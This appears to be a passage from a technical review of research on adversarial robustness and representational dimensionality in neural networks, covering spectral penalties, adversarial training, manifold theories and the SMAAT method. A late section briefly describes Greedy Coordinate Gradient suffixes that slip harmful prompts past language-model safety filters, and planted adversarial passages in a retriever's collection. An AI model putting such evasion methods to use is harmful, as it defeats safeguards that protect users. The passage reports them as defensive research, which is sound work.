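Nassar, Sokol and colleagues did this in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*. They trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. For a layer with $N$ units and eigenvalues $\lambda_n$, the penalty is

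$$R = \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{n=10}^{N} \left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n} - 1\right)^2 + \max\left(0, \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n} - 1\right)\right],$$

where β sets the strength and the target $\gamma_n$ is proportional to $1/n$, scaled to equal the layer's own tenth eigenvalue at $n = 10$. The first nine eigenvalues are free, because the mouse's power law began at about the tenth. The second term punishes only eigenvalues that are too large. An eigenvalue 20 per cent above its target adds 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 to the sum, while one 20 per cent below adds only 0.04. The penalty therefore resists a spectrum that is too flat more strongly than one that is too steep.

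Nassar and colleagues used a target exponent of 1 because they assumed that the digits vary in enough ways for the smoothness limit to be about 1. Nobody had established the actual number of ways.

They attacked their simplest network, which had one hidden layer of 2,000 units, in two ways. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel once, by a fixed amount ε, in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent takes 40 smaller steps and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value, which usually makes it the stronger attack. Under both attacks, the network with the penalty kept much more of its accuracy than the same network without it, although its training included no adversarial images. They report the gains only as curves, averaged over three training runs. The main text shows results for the best of three penalty strengths, which slightly overstates the method's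 benefit.

The gain agrees with the conjecture that a 1/n code is robust. But the penalty had also raised the dimensionality, since the regularized network needed far more directions than the ordinary one to account for 90 per cent of the variance. The smoothness argument behind the conjecture does not, alone, give a reason to expect higher dimensionality to help.

### Whitening and the layers in between

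The smoothness theorem concerns only the relation between the stimulus and the final code. If the theorem were a complete account, only the spectrum of the last hidden layer would matter. Nassar and colleagues tested this prediction on two deeper networks. One was a dense network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. The other was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image.

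In the dense network, shaping the spectrum of only the last hidden layer did not improve robustness, but shaping all three layers did. In the convolutional network, shaping the last layer was enough, and extending the penalty to the other layers added little. Even with the penalty on every layer, the spectra of the earlier layers moved towards 1/n without reaching it.

The researchers also deliberately gave the second hidden layer a flat spectrum (α = 0), the worst case according to the theory. They did this by whitening the layer's activations, whereas Stringer and colleagues had whitened photographs. Whitening makes the activations uncorrelated and gives every direction the same variance. The dense network became more fragile. Adding the penalty to the third layer gave that layer the desired 1/n tail but did not restore the lost robustness.

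A small calculation suggests why. Suppose one direction in the second layer has a ten-thousandth of the variance of the strongest direction. To equalize their variances, whitening has to stretch the weak direction 100 times as much as the strong one. A previously negligible perturbation along the weak direction may then be as large as an ordinary difference between two digits. The penalty on the third layer depends only on how clean images spread out, so it does little to make the network remove the amplified perturbation.

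However, the flat spectrum cannot be the whole cause of the damage. Whitening is linear, so the next layer's weights could undo it exactly and leave the network as robust as before, but training evidently did not produce such weights.

Nassar and colleagues also trained networks with Jacobian regularization, which penalizes the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels without constraining the eigenspectrum. These networks withstood the attacks better than the spectrally regularized ones, and their spectra did not follow 1/n. The gap was smaller against random noise, and among the convolutional networks the spectrally regularized ones did better. In the published reviews of *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, one reviewer concluded that a 1/n spectrum is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. Another noticed that the spectra under Jacobian regularization seemed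 to fall much faster than 1/n, and asked what would happen with a larger exponent.

### A search over exponents

Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues answered that question in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*. Their penalty is simpler, because they just fitted a straight line to the eigenspectrum on a log-log plot, took the exponent α from its slope, and added $\beta\,|\alpha - \alpha_{\text{target}}|$ to the training objective. They tried targets from 0.6 to 5, with a weak and a strong setting of β. Their networks were similar to those of Nassar and colleagues, but they also trained the convolutional one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used the same two attacks, at strengths that roughly halved accuracy.

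| Network and data | Exponents with the best accuracy | Exponents with the best robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, one hidden layer, MNIST | About 3 | Higher was generally better |
| Dense, three hidden layers, MNIST | About 2.4 to 3 | About 2 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Lower values, no clear peak | No clear peak |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Below 1 | About 3 |

The mouse's exponent, α = 1, was a reasonable choice only for the convolutional network on MNIST, where α made little difference. On photographs, the task closest to what a visual cortex does, a flatter spectrum improved accuracy on clean images, but a steeper one improved robustness. Anyone using α to predict how good a network is would therefore need to specify whether they mean accuracy or robustness.

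One comparison serves as a control. When the target happened to leave the shallow network with the same α as the unregularized network, the weak penalty did not affect robustness. The benefit therefore came from changing α, or from something that changed with it, rather than from simply adding a training term.

Nassar and colleagues made a shallow network more robust by raising its dimensionality, but Gerum and colleagues made nearly the same network more robust by lowering it. Several differences between the studies could explain the opposite results. Nassar and colleagues used sigmoid units and rescaled each unit's activations during training, while Gerum and colleagues used tanh units. The penalties also differ. Nassar and colleagues' penalty acts on each eigenvalue separately, while Gerum and colleagues' penalty constrains only the average slope of the spectrum, so spectra with quite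 different shapes can satisfy it. Neither paper determines which of these differences is responsible.

Gerum and colleagues suggest that a brain needs many dimensions because it has many tasks, while a network that only sorts images into ten classes does better with a few relevant features. They also discuss work by Ghosh and colleagues, who measured networks trained without any spectral penalty and found the best accuracy at an exponent of about 1. The two findings are compatible if successful networks tend to reach that exponent for other reasons. In that case, α could still help predict performance, but forcing a network to have that α would not improve its performance.

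### Robust networks and the macaque

In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues instead tested whether networks that other training methods had already made more robust had developed spectra resembling that of V1, the primary visual cortex. They compared 14 networks that had undergone some form of robust training, mostly on adversarial examples, with 26 that had not. All 40 classified photographs from ImageNet, a far harder task than MNIST.

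The clearest result came from comparing robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture. In two widely used designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the robust version had a higher exponent than the ordinary one across the layers, and most other pairs showed the same pattern. Robust training moved the exponents only slightly towards the monkey's value, and they were still well below 1.

Across all 40 networks, the exponent α had a correlation of 0.362 with accuracy under attack (p = 0.022), which accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in robustness. The researchers measured α at the layer whose activations best predicted the responses of real neurons, and the correlation did not hold up when they chose that layer with a different regression method. The paper's discussion describes robustness and the exponent as uncorrelated across models. Robustness correlated much more strongly,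 at 0.772, with how well a network predicted the responses of V1 neurons.

The study is limited in two ways by its 166 recorded neurons, which supply both the target exponent and the basis for choosing the layer. A recording of 166 neurons has at most 166 eigenvalues, but Kong and colleagues fitted the networks' exponents from the 10th eigenvalue to the 999th, so the monkey and the networks cannot have been compared over the same range. Few spectra are perfectly straight on a log-log plot, and *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) warns that fitted slopes depend on the range. It restricts its own comparisons to the 11th through 200th eigenvalues. Over that range, the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 have an exponent of 1.35, so a layer that only copied the image would have a steeper spectrum than the mouse's.

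Making a network more brain-like also changed its dimensionality in different directions across the pairs. Kong and colleagues' networks started with exponents below 1, so moving towards the brain's exponent reduced their dimensionality. Nassar and colleagues' shallow network gained dimensions as it approached the same target. Gerum and colleagues found that robustness in several networks kept improving well beyond an exponent of 1, so an optimum at 1 may not explain both results.

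A broader measure of similarity to the brain was only weakly related to robustness in one study. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 image models on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that scores models against neural recordings, human behaviour and performance on visual tasks. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at three small perturbation sizes. The average neural score explained 9 per cent of the variation in robustness at the smallest size and 3 per cent at the largest, though the 3 per cent could have been due to chance.

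Single benchmarks predicted robustness better, but some correlated positively with it and others negatively. Under the strongest attack, the best neural predictor was how closely a network matched responses to natural textures in V2, the area after V1. None of the listed benchmarks measures the eigenspectrum, so the study does not test the 1/n idea directly, but it does make the correlation of 0.772 look less general. Over a third of Kong and colleagues' networks had been trained specifically for robustness, and a difference between those networks and the rest could account for much of the correlation.

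Hoak and colleagues also had to exclude seven models with a front end built to imitate V1, because these models altered or masked their gradients. When gradients are masked, an attack fails because it has no useful gradient to follow, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Hoak and colleagues suspect that earlier reports overestimated these models' robustness for this reason.

Even when a property correlates very strongly with robustness, training networks to have it may not make them robust. Kong and colleagues had suggested that a steeper spectrum reflects less reliance on fine detail, and that training networks to prefer coarser features might make them robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, examined networks trained to match activity in the human visual system. Among these networks and their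 controls, reliance on a middle band of detail correlated with robustness at 0.98. The researchers then trained new networks to rely on that band by scrambling the other detail in some of the training images. Robustness did not improve and in some cases fell. Training networks to prefer coarse detail made them modestly more robust, although it shifted their reliance much further than training on brain activity had. The experiment concerns detail in images, not eigenvalues, but the correlation it tested was far stronger than any that Kong and colleagues found for the exponent.

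### Spectrum or sensitivity?

A penalty on the eigenspectrum may also change how strongly the network amplifies small changes in its input. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, show why amplification matters. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the representation of image $x$ at the last hidden layer, and let $\Delta_x$ be the length of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. They prove that

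$$\Delta_x \ge \frac{\theta_x\, \lVert \Phi(x) \rVert}{\max_y \lVert \nabla \Phi(y) \rVert},$$

where $\theta_x$ measures how well the representation lines up with the output weights that favour the right class over the wrong one. The matrix $\nabla\Phi$, called the Jacobian, describes how each activation responds to each pixel, and its norm is the largest factor by which the network stretches any tiny change. The maximum runs over all images $y$ within a set distance of $x$. If every activation becomes 1,000 times larger, the top and bottom of the fraction grow together and the guarantee stays the same. What counts is amplification relative to the size of the representation.

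Calculating the Jacobian's norm during training takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues penalize the largest singular values of the layers' weight matrices, which limit the norm and are easier to compute. A layer's largest singular value is the most that its weights can stretch any input. If the activation function's slope never exceeds 1, the product of these values across layers is an upper limit on how much the whole network can amplify a change in its input. For three layers, reducing each value from 2 to 1.5 lowers this limit from 8 to about 3.4. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these values over the hidden layers. It leaves out the output layer, which users often replace when they apply a trained network to a new task.

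This method limits one singular value per weight matrix. Despite the word "spectral", it does not set the eigenspectrum of the representations, so α remains free. Yang and colleagues tested it with an attack that uses only the network's outputs to search for the nearest misclassified image. The penalty still made that image more distant on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though only slightly for a CIFAR-10 network trained without labels. The gain was substantial for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. All versions of that network reached 96 per cent accuracy on clean images, but their robustness differed greatly. Adding a penalty during the adaptation stage usually made the results worse.

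Two networks can have the same spectrum but very different sensitivities, as a toy example with two inputs and two units shows. Suppose the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.0001. A network that copies both inputs has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.0001 and amplifies nothing. A network that copies the first input and multiplies the second by 100 has eigenvalues of 1 and 1, and it amplifies perturbations to the second input a hundredfold. But if both inputs had a variance of 1, copying them would also produce eigenvalues of 1 and 1, without amplifying anything.

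The eigenspectrum of clean images also contains no information about directions in which those images never vary. For example, pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black. A network could be very sensitive to changes in these pixels without any visible effect on its eigenvalues, and an attacker can change the pixels.

The toy network also suggests how a steep spectrum could help without dimensionality being the cause. Natural images vary little in their fine detail, so a network with a steep spectrum probably amplifies that detail less. This lower sensitivity alone could explain the results of Gerum and colleagues. It explains the results for Nassar and colleagues' shallow network less well, because flattening a spectrum should amplify fine detail more, unless the network flattened its spectrum by shrinking its largest responses.

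The best evidence for the sensitivity explanation is that Jacobian regularization gave more robustness than the 1/n penalty without producing a 1/n spectrum. However, one reviewer of *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* pointed out that the accuracy curve for Jacobian regularization never reached zero, and asked for a check that it eventually would. The same reviewer was satisfied that gradient masking had not produced the spectral penalty's gains, because accuracy with that penalty fell to zero under large enough perturbations.

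Limiting amplification seems the more likely explanation for most of these gains, but no study here settles the matter. A decisive experiment would vary α while holding the Jacobian's norm fixed relative to the size of the representation, then vary that relative norm while holding α fixed.

### Larger data and stronger attacks

The attacks in the two penalty studies were weak by present standards. Both papers describe projected gradient descent with steps proportional to the gradient, so the attack barely moves the image when the gradient is small, even if an adversarial example is nearby. Sigmoid and tanh units level off for large inputs, which makes small gradients more likely. The fast gradient sign method ignores the gradient's size and gave similar results, so small steps probably do not fully explain the findings. AutoAttack would be a better test, since one of its four attacks needs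 no gradients.

Later work has mostly addressed the question indirectly. Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained a dense network one layer at a time, holding the ratio of between-class to within-class distances at a chosen value in each layer. This network was more robust than one trained in the usual way, and the tail of its eigenspectrum fell faster. The entropy of the normalized spectrum, and therefore the effective rank, also declined from layer to layer. The direction of the relationship agrees with the findings of Gerum and colleagues. But the method changes how the classes are arranged as well as the spectrum. The main tests also used only MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, with random noise and the fast gradient sign method.

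In *Spec$^2$R*, Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026) improved adversarial robustness on ImageNet for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their method discourages features from varying rapidly between neighbouring patches. Although it is also called "spectral", it does not concern covariance eigenvalues, so its success does not replicate the 1/n result. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) did use AutoAttack, and found that robustness rose as dimensionality fell across 18 networks. However, they measured the dimensionality of the region of image space that a network assigns to a class, not of its representations.

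No one appears to have directly repeated either penalty experiment on ImageNet with AutoAttack. One likely reason is the amount of computation required. Estimating all the eigenvalues of a layer takes a training batch with at least as many images as the layer has units. A reviewer noted that the code of Nassar and colleagues used batches of up to 6,000 images even for MNIST. The first layer of a ResNet-50 produces about 800,000 activations per image, so a batch would need more than half of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images. A penalty on the network's last hidden layer would be feasible, because that layer has only 2,048 units. In the small convolutional network of Nassar and colleagues, shaping the last hidden layer alone was enough to improve robustness.

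## Adversarial vulnerability and dimensionality across trained networks

The spectral penalties pushed a network towards a chosen eigenspectrum, but dimensionality also varies between networks for other reasons, such as their architecture, their training method or a penalty aimed at another property. Studies of these differences mostly link lower dimensionality to better resistance to adversarial attacks. However, their measures of dimensionality are hard to compare, and one theory of why attacks work predicts that having too few dimensions makes networks vulnerable.

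### Class selectivity, corruption and attack

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed dimensionality indirectly, by controlling how strongly each unit prefers one class of image. They measured this preference, called class selectivity, as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

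where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. A unit that averages 3 for its favourite class and 1 for the rest scores 0.5.

The researchers subtracted α times the network's mean selectivity from the quantity that training minimizes. (This α is not the spectral exponent.) A positive α makes units more selective and a negative one makes them less so. The researchers trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the smaller ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

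Less selective networks were more robust to image corruption. For ResNet-18, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5 to 17 per cent at the best setting, and accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption. Accuracy on clean images also changes with selectivity, so an earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), divided corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy. By that measure, robustness still improved for 12 of the 15 types.

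For adversarial attacks, the relationship was reversed. The more selective networks kept more of their accuracy under both the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, once the perturbations were large enough to outweigh differences in accuracy on clean images. Training for robustness also changed selectivity. Training on attacked images increased it, while AugMix, a training method that improves robustness to corruption, reduced it.

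To explain the reversal, Leavitt and Morcos measured each layer's dimensionality as the number of principal components needed to account for 95 per cent of its variance. The less selective networks had higher-dimensional representations in the first nine layers of ResNet-18 and in every layer of ResNet-20. A nonlinear estimate of intrinsic dimension gave similar results. They also measured the dimensionality of the differences between each layer's activations for clean and perturbed images. It was higher in less selective networks, and in early layers it rose more under attack than under corruption.

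They suggest that units in a less selective network respond more consistently to perturbations, so an attacker can affect many of them at once. A corruption such as fog isn't targeted at any particular weakness, and spreading its effect over many units may dilute it.

This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary dimensionality on its own. The less selective networks also had a larger Jacobian from pixels to output, so they amplified small changes more. That alone could explain their vulnerability, as it could explain the results with the spectral penalties. The dimensionality of a change also doesn't show how large the change is or whether it moves the image towards another class. Whatever the cause, the same networks rank in opposite orders on robustness to corruption and robustness to attack, so neither dimensionality nor any other single number can measure robustness in general.

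### Adversarial training and the curvature of the loss

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs. If $f_\theta$ is a network with weights θ, $x$ an input with the correct label $y$, and $\ell$ the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

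The inner maximization is an attack, usually projected gradient descent, with a perturbation δ no larger than ε. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Each step of the attack requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, reported that adversarial training lowers a network's "effective dimensionality", and that networks with a lower value are more robust. However, their measure describes the weights. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, whose eigenvalues $h_i$ show how sharply the loss curves in different directions as the weights change. The effective dimensionality is

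$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + z},$$

where $z$ is a positive constant. A direction with curvature far above $z$ adds nearly 1 to the total, and one with curvature far below $z$ adds nearly 0. With $z = 1$, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 give a total of 1.5.

This effective dimensionality can change while the dimensionality of the representations stays the same. ReLU units pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, so multiplying the weights and offsets going into a layer by 10 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 10 doesn't change the network's output for any input, or its robustness. The layer's activations all become 10 times as large, which leaves their participation ratio and effective rank unchanged. But the curvature with respect to the incoming weights falls by a factor of 100, and the curvature with respect to the outgoing weights rises by the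 same factor, so the effective dimensionality generally changes. The results of Khachaturov and Mullins are therefore not evidence about the dimensionality of representations.

The results are still relevant to the search for a single number that predicts robustness. The researchers compared ResNet, ShuffleNetV2 and YOLOv8 models on ImageNet, and ResNet, MobileNetV2, RepVGG, ShuffleNetV2 and VGG models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested each model with projected gradient descent, AutoAttack and random noise, and measured robustness as the share of clean accuracy that remained. Robustness generally fell roughly linearly as effective dimensionality rose. The main exceptions were ResNet on ImageNet and VGG on the CIFAR sets. Larger models within a family usually had lower effective dimensionality and were somewhat more robust, so the comparison doesn't fully separate effective dimensionality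 from model size.

In a further test, they compared training methods within three architectures. One method, adversarial weight perturbation, also perturbs the weights in the direction that increases the loss.

| Architecture | Fall in effective dimensionality with weight perturbation | Fall with weight perturbation and extra training data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 29.3% |
| WRN-28 | 23.2% | 30.4% |
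| WRN-34 | 19.1% | 31.3% |

A linear fit to effective dimensionality accounted for at least 73 per cent of the variation in relative robustness within each architecture (WRN-34 had the lowest $R^2$). Khachaturov and Mullins fitted the data after removing outliers, which they describe as mainly poorly pre-trained models. A drop of 10 in effective dimensionality was associated with a gain of about 5.5 percentage points in relative robustness. The falls in effective dimensionality under weight perturbation are not surprising, because a network that has learned to tolerate changes to its weights should have a flatter loss. They don't show that the flatness protects the network from changes to its input.

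Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, compared the representations of an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one, and versions with a noisy front end modelled on the primary visual cortex. They measured the width of the cloud of points belonging to one class as $R\sqrt{D}$, where $R$ is the cloud's radius and $D$ is its dimension. Under attack, the clouds in the last layer before classification widened fastest in the ordinary network and slowest in the adversarially trained one.

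They then made a separate cloud for each of 100 images from 50 attacked versions of that image. Adversarial training kept the width of these clouds fairly stable from layer to layer. The clouds grew in both the ordinary network and the networks with noisy front ends, although the noisy networks were more robust. The noise also spreads out the representations of clean images, so they overlap with those of attacked images. Robustness can therefore arise in at least two ways, only one of which keeps the clouds narrow. A narrow cloud can also be high-dimensional, since a radius of 0.5 with 16 dimensions gives the same width as a radius of 1 with 4.

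### Attacks that leave the data manifold

One theory of adversarial examples starts from the fact that natural images fill very little of the space of possible images. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and almost every random choice of those values looks like static. Natural images are thought to lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An on-manifold change, such as tilting a handwritten digit, produces another plausible image. An off-manifold change produces a pattern that natural images never contain. Training includes no such patterns, so nothing forces the network's output for them to be sensible.

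*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reviews earlier versions of this theory. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued from geometry that adversarial examples lie off the manifold and are easier to find because many directions lead away from it. Stutz and colleagues also found that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and treated any on it as ordinary generalization errors. These early studies used only synthetic data and small image datasets.

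Salvatore and colleagues linked robustness to the dimensionality of image regions across 18 networks. Each region contains all the images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90 per cent confidence. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, such a region had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. They argue that if the "cat" region fills nearly every dimension of image space, any picture of a dog must be close to it.

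They support the argument with a toy model in which the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is an average radius. The first term arises because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds one such difference. For CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. That is a large drop, but the attacks in the study could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, which limits the squared length of a perturbation to about 3. The toy model agrees with the direction of the effect without explaining why such small attacks succeed.

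The way the regions were sampled is also a problem. Sampling started from random noise, which already has nearly the maximum participation ratio, and adjusted it until the network was confident enough. A fragile network becomes confident after a small adjustment, so the final images keep most of the dimensionality of the noise, whereas a robust network requires larger changes. The measured dimensionality therefore probably depends in part on how easy the network is to fool, which is what it is meant to explain. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the region for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", which fits this suspicion.

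### Intrinsic dimension by layer

In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2025), Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues apply the manifold theory inside the network to explain why adversarial training affects image models and encoder language models differently. In image models, it greatly improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Encoder language models, such as BERT, turn a whole text into representations for tasks like classification. In these models, adversarial training improves robustness less but leaves clean accuracy intact or even improves it. Their 2024 preprint, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, gives typical figures. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rises by about 40 points and clean accuracy falls by 8. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, robust accuracy rises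 by about 10 points and clean accuracy by 1.

Altinisik and colleagues use a flat approximation of the manifold to decide whether an attacked input is on it at a given layer. They keep just enough leading eigenvectors of the layer's covariance matrix to reconstruct the representations of clean inputs to within a set error. They count an attacked input as off-manifold if its reconstruction error exceeds that limit. This test misses any departure from the manifold that stays within the span of those eigenvectors. If clean representations lie on a ring, for example, the centre of the ring is far from all of them but has no reconstruction error, because it lies in the same plane.

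They also estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension from the distances to the two nearest neighbours, then divided it by the hidden width. When this ratio is low, the data occupy few of the available dimensions and a perturbation is more likely to leave the manifold. The ratio fell with depth in two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa. It rose with depth in three image models (ViT, DeiT and VGG-13) and in three decoder language models, which generate text one token at a time (Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters). With few exceptions, layers with a lower ratio had more off-manifold attacks.

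Standard adversarial training perturbs the input or the first layer. According to the theory, these perturbations are mostly off-manifold in image models, so the network learns to handle inputs unlike any natural image. This makes it robust but somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. In encoders, the first layer has a high intrinsic dimension relative to its width, so the perturbed inputs stay closer to the manifold. They act more like extra training data, which improves clean accuracy but adds little robustness.

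The explanation fits the pattern, but eight models are a small sample, and image models differ from language models in many other ways. Dividing by width also changes the trend across layers in convolutional networks. Their intrinsic dimension typically rises through the early layers and then falls, while the ratio of intrinsic dimension to width keeps rising only because the layers get narrower.

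Altinisik and colleagues turned the theory into a training method, SMAAT (Scalable Manifold Aware Adversarial Training). It estimates the intrinsic dimension of every layer and selects the layer with the lowest, or the deepest of these if several tie. It creates adversarial examples by perturbing that layer's activations instead of the input. In BERT and RoBERTa the method always selected the last layer, so computing the attack no longer required passing through the rest of the network. In image models and decoders the first layer has the lowest intrinsic dimension, so SMAAT becomes ordinary adversarial training.

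The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa on AG News, IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews, using three attacks that replace words. The table gives average accuracy under attack, in per cent. FreeLB++ is an existing method that perturbs the first layer.

| Model and data | Standard training | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 34.2 | 47.1 | 73.5 |
| BERT, IMDB | 8.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
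| BERT, Yelp | 8.0 | 10.6 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 30.5 | 55.8 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 3.8 | 18.1 | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 15.7 | 39.9 | 82.6 |

SMAAT never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.5 points. FreeLB++ had the highest clean accuracy in four of the six cases, as the theory predicts for perturbations close to the manifold.

The method also improved safety filters, classifiers that screen a language model's prompts for harmful content. An attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient adds a string of tokens to a harmful prompt to get it past the filter. On AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, standard filters caught none of the attacked prompts, while SMAAT filters caught between 97.5 and 100 per cent. The results were less consistent on a second dataset, HH-RLHF, where the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 96.8 per cent for RoBERTa but only from 26.4 to 51.6 per cent for BERT.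 BERT already reached 48.5 per cent with FreeLB++.

A third test used a retriever, a model that finds relevant passages for a language model to draw on. After an attacker planted 50 adversarial passages in the collection, the standard retriever kept all of them out of its top ten results in 26.1 per cent of searches, compared with 85.7 per cent for the SMAAT retriever.

How much time the method saves is less clear. The preprint reports that SMAAT needs 25 to 33 per cent of the GPU time of standard adversarial training, which makes it three to four times as fast. The abstract of the 2025 version instead reports a cut of 25 to 33 per cent, which would make it at most one and a half times as fast.

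These large gains in robustness don't show that low-dimensional models are more robust. For the encoders, the researchers froze all the layers before the one they selected and perturbed the representation that enters the classifier. Adversarial training therefore could not change the dimensionality of that representation, but it made the models far more robust. The researchers used intrinsic dimension to choose where to apply the training. As a predictor of the finished models' robustness, it would have given the standard and SMAAT versions the same score.

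The chosen layer may also work well for reasons other than its intrinsic dimension. Applying adversarial training at deeper layers of BERT made it more robust on Yelp. Those layers have lower intrinsic dimension, but they are also closer to the output. Altinisik and colleagues report that training at the last layer is not sufficient in general, which is some evidence that closeness to the output is not the whole explanation. A stronger test would use a model whose intrinsic dimension is lowest in a middle layer.

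### The dimension of medical and natural images

Some of the variation in vulnerability may come from the data. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, studied seven sets of medical images, such as chest X-rays and brain scans, and four of natural images. They estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension from the pixels, using Levina and Bickel's nearest-neighbour method with 20 neighbours. They then trained six convolutional networks on each dataset to distinguish two classes, using 500 to 1,750 images.

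Theory gives a reason to expect data with more dimensions to be harder to learn. If $N$ training images lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new image to the nearest training image shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$. The test loss should then scale roughly as

$$L \propto K N^{-1/d},$$

where $K$ describes how abruptly the correct label can change from one image to a similar one. With 1,750 images, going from 10 dimensions to 20 would raise the loss by about 45 per cent. Within each type of image, the networks' loss did generally rise with the dimension of the data. But networks trained on medical images did much worse than those trained on natural images of similar dimension.

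Konz and Mazurowski attribute at least part of this gap to $K$, which they call label sharpness. They estimate $K$ by finding the two most similar images with different labels in a set of 1,000. The more similar the two images are, the higher $K$ is. $K$ was typically about $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ for medical datasets and $1 \times 10^{-4}$ for natural image datasets. This makes sense because a small tumour changes the correct label of a breast scan while leaving most of the image the same.

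They also linked label sharpness, $K$, to vulnerability to attacks. They derived a lower bound, proportional to $1/K$, on the size of the perturbation needed to fool a well-trained network. In experiments with the fast gradient sign method, networks trained on datasets with sharper labels tended to have larger increases in loss. The intrinsic dimension $d$ does not appear in the bound. Medical and natural datasets both cover a range of dimensions, so dimension alone would not have shown that the medical models were more vulnerable.

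The theoretical part of this argument may not apply to adversarial images, because the estimate of $K$ compares only real images. Konz and Mazurowski note that their smoothness assumptions do not cover adversarially perturbed ones. If attacks mostly move images off the manifold, as in the manifold theory, sharpness measured on the manifold does not necessarily limit how the network behaves off it. The experimental link between sharpness and vulnerability does not depend on these assumptions, but it was measured with a weak attack.

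Konz and Mazurowski also extended their scaling law to the intrinsic dimension of the learned representations, and showed that the dimension of the data is an approximate upper limit on the dimension of the representations. Two networks trained on different datasets can therefore differ in representational dimension because of the data alone. A study comparing such networks would need to rule this out before linking the difference to robustness.

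### More features than dimensions

Another explanation of adversarial examples concerns how many features a layer has to represent. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "has wheels", that the network represents as a direction in activation space. A layer with 100 units has room for only 100 perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most inputs, the network can represent many more than 100 by letting their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The cost is interference. When a later layer reads feature $j$ by projecting the representation onto its direction $v_j$, it gets

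$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The sum is usually small because few features are active at once. An attacker, however, can activate many of them slightly. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1. Raising each one by 0.1 adds only 0.01 apiece, but together they add 0.5 to the reading of a feature that the attacker never touched.

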